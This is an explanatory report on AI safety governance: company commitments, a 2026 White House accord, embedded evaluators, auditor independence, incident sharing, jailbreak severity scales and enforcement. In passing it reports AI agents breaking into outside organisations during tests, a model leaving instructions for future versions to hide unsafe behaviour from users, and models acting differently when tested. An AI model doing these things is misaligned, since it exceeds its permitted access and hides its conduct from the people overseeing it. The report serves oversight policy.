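In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies on safety, security and trust (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Other companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only their public disclosures. The average score was a little over half, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, scored at least 60%.

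The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to publish details that could help thieves. The study concludes that the companies' actions remain highly uncertain. It attributes this to vague wording and the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the commitments or informing the public about them. For weight security, a confidential audit with a public verdict could supply the missing information without helping attackers.

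The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades a wider range of conduct. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven AI and governance experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a company survey. The table compares the companies' scores, out of 4.3, with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

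| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade for existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | D |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | F |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F |
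| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F |

Existential safety, which covers preparation for catastrophic loss of control, was the weakest area across the industry. Small changes in the overall scores mean little, because the summer edition added two indicators and the experts chose their own weights. OpenAI lost a letter grade because of a 0.03 difference in its score. Scores at xAI and DeepSeek fell much further.

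The experts graded companies against absolute standards, so the index measures how good their practices are more than whether they keep their promises. A company that promised very little and did all of it would still score badly. The most relevant finding for compliance is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally near dangerous thresholds. An auditor would need the earlier versions of each company's policy as well as the current one to notice this, since a company can comply fully with a promise it has just rewritten.

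### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The text is 308 words long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

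1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

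The accord has no legal force, and Trump described it as "morally binding". According to Mondaq, the signatories did not name the auditors or specify the qualifications, independence and methods required of them. They also did not say whether anyone must publish the findings or what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem, and they set no penalties and put no agency in charge. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that the White House did not answer directly when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies.

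The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by giving someone outside the company the job of checking. But Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, points out that the earlier commitments contained specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls are "operating as intended" even if the company designed them to do very little. Mondaq defends the accord's brevity, arguing that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The signatories also accepted that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense.

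Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The commitment on the committee has the weakest wording, although directors are the only people in the four layers who can overrule management. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the one for minimum standards, so the first contracts may have to define the audit without those standards.

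### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September, could provide the accord's third layer. An early trial had strict terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and they could not take their OpenAI-issued devices out of the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

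Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic also gave a METR team nearly the same access as its own staff. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

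OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's terms at Anthropic, drawing on the announcements reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Six people with company laptops, office space and the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | No prior approval; Anthropic may remove narrow categories of information, and METR may dispute the removals |
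| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed models and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records for that run | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
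| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and test results for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter an employee worried about a cover-up. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist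 for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can therefore withhold evidence, but it can't fully control what readers infer from the refusal.

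thezvi objects that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. For a pact between companies, this is the most serious gap. Knowing whether one training run produced a deceptive model is valuable, but it does not tell a competitor whether OpenAI would stop the next run if its rules required it. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, which would have come closer to that question.

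Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further and accused the company of retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to speak frankly to evaluators.

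### What happened when factories could not choose their auditors

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to pass environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A two-year experiment changed this for some of them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and randomly placed 233 under a new one, which 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, describes. It had four parts:

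- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the auditor found.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Under the new one, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie. The plants also cut their pollution in response, which suggests that some had been relying on their auditors to hide it.

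A simple comparison shows why the changes might work together. Suppose an auditor gains G by pleasing a client, mainly through repeat business, and loses L if someone exposes a false report, which happens with probability p. The auditor does better by reporting honestly when p × L is larger than G. If G is 10 and L is 50, inspectors have to expose more than 20% of false reports. Random assignment brings G close to zero because the client can no longer reward the auditor with another contract, so even occasional repeat visits are enough to deter false reports. But since the experiment introduced the changes as a package, it cannot show how much each one contributed.

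The accord lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds Faculty's work directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty's appointment would not meet that condition, though nothing suggests that Faculty has misreported anything.

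The signatories could copy parts of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. Each could pay into a common fund in proportion to its revenue and let an outside body assign its auditors from a list of qualified candidates. A second team could then repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests. A government that wanted to go further could license the auditors.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. Inspectors in Gujarat could take a second reading from a chimney, but no instrument measures whether a developer has "contained" catastrophic risk. Repeat checks would work for narrower claims, such as whether monitoring was switched on during a particular training run. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* explains that the state pollution regulator also took part from the start and approved the changes. No agency supervises the accord. And with six signatories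 and few competent evaluators, frequent random reassignment would waste the months each team had spent learning one company's systems.

Auditors paid from a pool would still depend on developers for access, as non-profit evaluators may even when they refuse developers' money. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A duty to admit evaluators would weaken that pressure, because developers could no longer deny them access over a critical report.

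### Misleading tests and unpublished results

Auditors tend to examine what they can measure. They can count the harmful requests a model refuses more easily than they can judge whether managers would act on a warning. Even results they can count may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that systems of several interacting agents have many more sources of variation than a single model.

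A company could also raise its score by publishing a safety document before anyone knows whether its employees follow it. The Future of Life Institute suggests ways for companies to raise their future grades with "relatively modest effort", and tells four of the nine companies to publish a full safety framework. Publication is still useful because it gives outsiders something to check.

Another problem is that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

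Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks. If it behaves the same way under test, an evaluator who runs 300 independent trials has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model recognises 80% of the trials as tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 45%. Running more trials of the same kind helps less than making the trials look like real work or examining records of what the model did in real use. For this reason, Apollo's assessment at OpenAI includes tests and internal use. It also covers whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

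Evaluators who find a problem may be unable to disclose it. One contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. On 5 October, weeks after publicly endorsing editorial independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it only redacted confidential information and was not seeking to approve whole reports.

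Developers have legitimate secrets, and a report that revealed how close a company was to its next model could also intensify competition, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. But trade secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters.

When companies remove information from a published evaluation, evaluators can reduce the damage by describing what is missing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A competitor therefore has to trust METR, rather than OpenAI, about whether anything important was removed.

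## Sharing warnings and preparing joint responses

If an evaluator finds a flaw in one company's model, its rivals' models may have it too, because frontier developers build similar systems in similar ways. Finding the flaw lowers the shared risk only if the other developers hear about it in time and somebody acts. A warning system therefore needs a duty or reason to report, protection for those who report, a recipient they trust, a common severity scale and an agreed response. Aviation has had most of these since the 1970s.

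### How aviation came to report its near misses

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for telling other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA airliner on the same approach hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots hesitated to use it because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works in four steps:

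1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes a dangerous event, without needing an employer's permission.
2. NASA's analysts read the report, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove anything that identifies the person.
3. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or another body that can deal with it, for example by correcting a chart.
4. The anonymous version goes into a public database, where airlines and researchers can look for patterns.

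The FAA also encourages reporting by normally waiving the penalty when a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how common a danger is, but one detailed report may be enough to reveal a misleading chart.

AI has too few frontier developers for this kind of anonymity. Removing a pilot's name hides them among hundreds of thousands of others, but a report about a thousand agents escaping from a test of an unreleased model could come from only a handful of companies. An AI scheme would also have to protect employees from their employer, which holds most of the evidence and may not want to share it. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a fault, and its alerts are useful largely because the FAA can.

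### The frontier companies' private channel

The Frontier Model Forum has run the main warning channel between AI developers since March 2025, when all its members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

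The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). The Forum says this improved members' security, but it doesn't say how many warnings members shared or give an example of a fix, so outsiders cannot tell how much the sharing helps.

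Warnings about capabilities could also intensify the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, because a company that warns others about its model's new hacking ability also reveals how far it has got. The limits on use forbid competitors to build on that information, but their managers will still know it when they decide how fast to move.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes continuous, voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, which is formal notice to an authority after a defined event, and from incident response, which is containing the damage. It argues that near misses usually belong in voluntary sharing. If the law required companies to report every anomaly, serious warnings could get lost among trivial ones.

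The Forum's members would have to obey any reporting law, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. Aviation partly supports their position, since pilots also choose whether to report near misses. But pilots report to an outside body, while the Forum's members report to one another.

### How the July breaches came to light

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how quickly a warning would reach the people who needed it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), METR's investigation and SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

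| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents, taking part in an internal cyber test, break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the breach public |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports |

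The victim announced the breach four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so OpenAI's systems held plenty of evidence. OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, so it would have met a legal deadline of, say, three days from discovery, even though the attack had ended a week earlier. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does little about slow detection unless companies must also monitor their systems.

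Hugging Face's announcement gave every developer a reason to check whether its own agents were involved. If developers had already agreed to search their records within a day of such an announcement, OpenAI might have found out by 17 July that its agents were involved. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but it would have given OpenAI three more days to contain the agents and help the victim. The Forum's agreement could not guarantee that a warning would reach Hugging Face, which was not a member.

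At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If Anthropic had noticed the error in the spring and told its rivals, OpenAI would have had a reason to inspect its own test systems before July. OpenAI might still have missed the problem, because its models escaped from a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's had an open connection. United's warning in 1974 more closely matched the accident that followed.

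### Channels open to more organisations

Hugging Face then led the drafting of a broader system with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that had formed eight days earlier, proposed this system as the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. An organisation would report an incident or near miss in confidence. SAFE would analyse the report, notify anyone affected, look for failures that recur across its membership and recommend ways to prevent them.

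Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the SAFE proposal focuses on learning rather than blame and promises independent governance, so that no single vendor can control the findings. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that existing systems for disclosing software flaws do not suit AI agents. When an agent finds and uses access it should not have, there may be no faulty code to repair. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

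SAFE would reach many organisations outside the Forum, including potential victims. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the proposal, so it did not include the developers of the models involved in the July incidents. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups and could pass lessons between them, as far as their confidentiality duties allow.

On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot programme in which interested countries would test secure ways of sharing serious AI failures and near misses, including those that caused no harm. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reports that he cited aviation as the model. His suggestion followed a call for controls on frontier AI, which 21 countries signed at first and nine more joined later. The United States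 and China did not sign. A pilot without them could still collect reports from governments and businesses that use American and Chinese models, but it could not require the developers of those models to report what they see during training.

### Why companies hold warnings back

Reporting invites free-riding too, since the company that reports bears the embarrassment and the legal risk.

Suppose ten companies each have one near miss caused by the same weakness, and a central analyst will recognise the pattern if at least two of them report it. If each company has a 50% chance of reporting, the analyst has a 99% chance of seeing the pattern. That falls to 62% if each company has a 20% chance of reporting, and to 9% if each has a 5% chance. A warning system can therefore still work when many near misses go unreported, provided that reporting does not become rare.

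Lawyers may advise a company against sharing a warning because the report could show that the company broke a contract or a law, and a plaintiff could later use it in court. Competition law is another reason for caution, although the Frontier Model Forum says its procedures comply with antitrust rules. The Forum also warns that companies will limit what they share if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It proposes keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting.

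Legal protection helps, but too much could let a company hide a serious breach by labelling it a confidential lesson. An AI scheme could follow the example of the FAA's exceptions for crimes and accidents, protecting reports of near misses and honest mistakes while still requiring companies to tell anyone whose systems their models had entered. Outside testers can supply some of the warnings that companies withhold. In early August, as Muncaster notes, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations.

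### A common scale for jailbreaks

Whoever receives a warning must decide how urgent it is. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* recounts that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow range of cyber tasks. The company and the government had no agreed measure of how serious the jailbreak was. After restoring access in July, Anthropic proposed a severity scale so that developers and governments could discuss such cases in consistent terms.

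The Frontier Model Forum published its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores each one from 0 to 3 on four dimensions. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
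| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer the model throughout | A beginner can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a final rating from low to critical.

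Suppose a researcher with privileged access finds a jailbreak that makes a model attack one brand of router. The jailbroken model performs as well as it would without safeguards, and a beginner could use the technique. The table shows how the scores would change if somebody later published the technique, and again once free tools could do the same job.

| Stage | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
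|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the researcher knows | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| The technique is public | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Free tools do the same job | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The first and last sums are equal, but only the first jailbreak gives an attacker anything new. The framework therefore uses capability gain to limit how much the other scores can change the result. A score of zero means that ordinary security practices should handle the jailbreak, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

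Anthropic illustrates the same effect with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

This moving baseline is useful to engineers deciding which problem to fix first, but it would be a poor measure of total danger. If every developer's safeguards weakened together, each new jailbreak would score lower because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The fixed baselines that OpenAI and Anthropic use for biological weapons avoid this problem.

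The industry could also end up with several scales. Anthropic's draft has nearly the same four dimensions as the Forum's, but a 3 for capability gain is the top score in the Forum's draft, while Anthropic's goes up to 4. Anthropic also lets assessors raise the calculated rating, but never lower it. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum and could adopt the Forum's version once it is final. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, it plans to test the framework against different jailbreaks.

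Neither scale would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the models broke out of a test without anyone tricking them past their safeguards. Nuclear regulators have a broader scale, the International Nuclear Event Scale, which grades many kinds of events from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident). An equivalent for AI would have to cover agents that act without permission as well as people who misuse them.

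### Planning the response in advance

Even an accurate warning may arrive before anyone has decided what to do about it. In March 2026 Mengesha argued that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and largely neglect what companies, governments and others should do together when prevention fails. The policies set out when a company will add safeguards or withhold a model, but they include no agreed procedure for a model that copies itself outside its developer's control but cannot improve itself further, or for psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users. The people involved might discuss such cases with one another for the first time during a crisis.

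Other fields assign these jobs beforehand. US agencies bring together the operators of critical infrastructure in each sector, and the International Health Regulations require countries to pass on warnings of serious outbreaks within a set time. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to do something similar for AI. It would work as follows:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
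2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for the scenarios that concern them. A plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans, points out gaps and duplication, and suggests changes.
4. Drills and real incidents show where the plans and scenarios need revision.

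The scenarios could be open to many readers, while the plans stay restricted to the authority and the organisations that need them.

The table gives invented filings for a scenario in which an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers.

| Who files | Trigger | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Evidence of a copy outside its systems | Ask the cloud provider to close the account, which it expects to take an hour |
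| Cloud provider | A request from the developer | Close the account after a legal review of up to two days |
| Government agency | Reports from two separate organisations | Warn infrastructure operators |
| Electricity company | A government warning | Disconnect its own AI agents and use manual controls |

Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they could leave the agent running for two days after the developer expected it to stop. The electricity company might get no warning, because the agency needs two reports before it issues one and only the developer has evidence. The organisations could fix both problems in advance with little effort, for example by agreeing on an emergency contact and letting one credible report trigger the government warning.

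Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations' scores could also affect how often auditors visited them. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But a bond gives a company a reason to choose a trigger that will rarely be met, so reviewers would have to judge the triggers as strictly as the promised actions.

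He concedes that the registry could fail in several ways. The scenarios might be too narrow to include the next crisis or too numerous for anyone to prepare for properly. Organisations might file impressive plans that they lack the staff or intention to carry out, which might make everyone else feel safer than they should. Companies could press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, and officials could add some to expand their own powers.

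### Whether disclosure helps without enforcement

Mengesha accepts that a registry without enforcement cannot guarantee that anyone will follow a plan, but argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later because organisations need practice. He suggests starting with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. As evidence from health, he notes that many countries lack the capacity that the International Health Regulations require. This supports starting early, but it also shows that formal duties can remain unmet for years.

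Disclosure alone should help most when the parties already want to act together, as in a stag hunt. A cloud provider, for example, gains little from hosting an escaped agent and mainly needs to know whom to call and whether to believe the caller. Disclosure helps much less when the organisation that has to act would find it expensive. A company that promised to withdraw a profitable model after a serious incident could decide that the incident was not serious enough, and its rivals could only publicise the broken promise.

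Joint response plans need precise triggers, because players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments kept their pledges far more often when they knew the exact threshold for danger. A trigger such as "a copy of the model is running on a server we do not control" is therefore more likely to produce action than "a significant loss of control".

The existing AI channels are weakest at turning a warning into action. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits what members may do with a warning but does not require them to do anything, and SAFE would issue recommendations. The Forum cautions that being able to receive reports is different from being able to act on them. Without waiting for a law, members of either group could commit to acknowledging every serious warning, checking whether it applies to their own systems and replying by a fixed deadline. A member could still reply that it intends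 to do nothing, but the others would then know that they had to protect themselves.

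## Making it costly to break the rules

A company usually saves time or money by ignoring a warning or breaking any other promise in a safety pact. The other members can discourage this only if the company's expected loss is at least as large as its gain. As with the auditors in Gujarat, this means p × L must be at least G, where p is the chance of detection, L the total loss and G the gain.

The loss from being caught includes any fine and any benefits the company forfeits, such as customers, insurance or membership of a useful group. Suppose a developer gains 100 by skipping its tests and has a 20% chance of being caught. The loss has to be at least 500 to offset that gain. If expulsion from an industry body would cost the developer 350 in lost business, a fine of 150 makes up the rest. If better checking raises the chance of detection to 50%, a total loss of 200 is enough.

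A company cannot lose more than it has, so a start-up worth 300 would ignore the difference between a penalty of 300 and one of 500. To deter it, the chance of detection would have to rise to at least a third. This limit matters most for catastrophes, because the damage could far exceed the developer's assets and there might be nobody left to collect the penalty. Penalties for catastrophic risks therefore have to apply to the dangerous act, such as training a model without the promised safeguards, before any disaster follows.

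### Cooperation without an enforcer

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating by no longer cooperating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer got 3 if both were careful and 2 if both rushed, and a developer that rushed against a careful rival got 4. Suppose both start out careful, but if either rushes, the other rushes in every later round.

Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of its value now. δ is lower if the developers are impatient or doubt that there will be another round. Being careful for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Rushing is worth 4 now and 2 in each later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. So being careful is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating a careful rival, R is the payoff when both are careful and P is the payoff when both rush.

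If δ is 0.8, being careful is worth 15 and rushing is worth 12, so both developers stay careful without a regulator. Now suppose that rushing once also brings some chance of a decisive win, worth 30, which ends the rivalry. A rival's threat to rush in later rounds cannot deter a developer that has already won. Rushing becomes the better choice once the chance of such a win exceeds one in six, because 1/6 × 30 + 5/6 × 12 = 15. The developer only has to believe the chance is that high, so a company whose leaders expect the first advanced AI to settle the competition for good will not be deterred by what rivals might do later.

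Punishing can also cost the punisher money, which leads to what economists call second-order free-riding, where everyone wants a cheat punished but prefers that somebody else do it. Suppose a cloud provider would lose 10 in revenue by cutting off a developer that broke a pact, and that restoring discipline is worth 4 to each of the pact's five members, including the provider. Cutting off the developer would bring the group 20 in benefits but leave the provider 6 worse off, so the provider does nothing. The other members could compensate it from a common fund, or agree in advance to penalise any member that fails to act. But someone would have to impose that penalty, which creates the same free-riding problem again.

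The available tools differ a good deal in who has to bear this cost.

| Tool | Who applies it | What the rule-breaker loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated penalties | The other members | Little at first, more for repeated or serious breaches | The first breach may be the catastrophic one |
| Exclusion | The group | Benefits reserved for members | Costs little if outsiders get the same benefits |
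| Trade measures | Governments | Sales in members' markets | Retaliation |
| Access to chips and cloud | Suppliers, or governments through export controls | Computing power | Suppliers lose revenue too |
| Procurement | Public and large private buyers | Contracts | Buyers may value the product more than the rule |
| Liability | Victims, through the courts | Compensation and legal costs | Some harm is hard to trace, or too large to pay for |
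| Insurance | Insurers | Cover, or a lower premium | Insurers may refuse the risk instead of inspecting it |
| Consumer protection | Regulators | The freedom to make misleading claims, and sometimes money | A company that promised nothing has broken nothing |

Victims sue and insurers raise premiums in their own interest, so they are less tempted than a cloud provider to leave enforcement to others (second-order free-riding). Graduated penalties, which Ostrom found in many long-lived commons, are better suited to late reports and incomplete records than to a dangerous release.

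Exclusion from an industry group is often a weak penalty. Jennifer Nash points out in a study of trade associations' environmental codes that companies can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining.

### Clubs that charge for staying out

A club avoids this weakness by having members obey common rules and making non-members lose a benefit or pay a penalty. The economist William Nordhaus proposed using clubs to deal with climate change. He calculated that a country acting alone has little reason to cut emissions, because it considers only its own share of the damage. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of harm worldwide, a country with 10% of world output would put a price of only $2.50 on it.

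*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) describes a club whose members each set a domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, through a tax or tradable permits. Members also charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus rejected the more familiar idea of taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, because much of a country's pollution comes from things it does not export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

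Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. The target carbon price always equals the assumed global damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Each region joins the coalition only if membership serves its own economic interest, and a coalition is stable only if no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

| Target price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | What it takes to get them in |
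|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A tariff of about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | A tariff of about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region |

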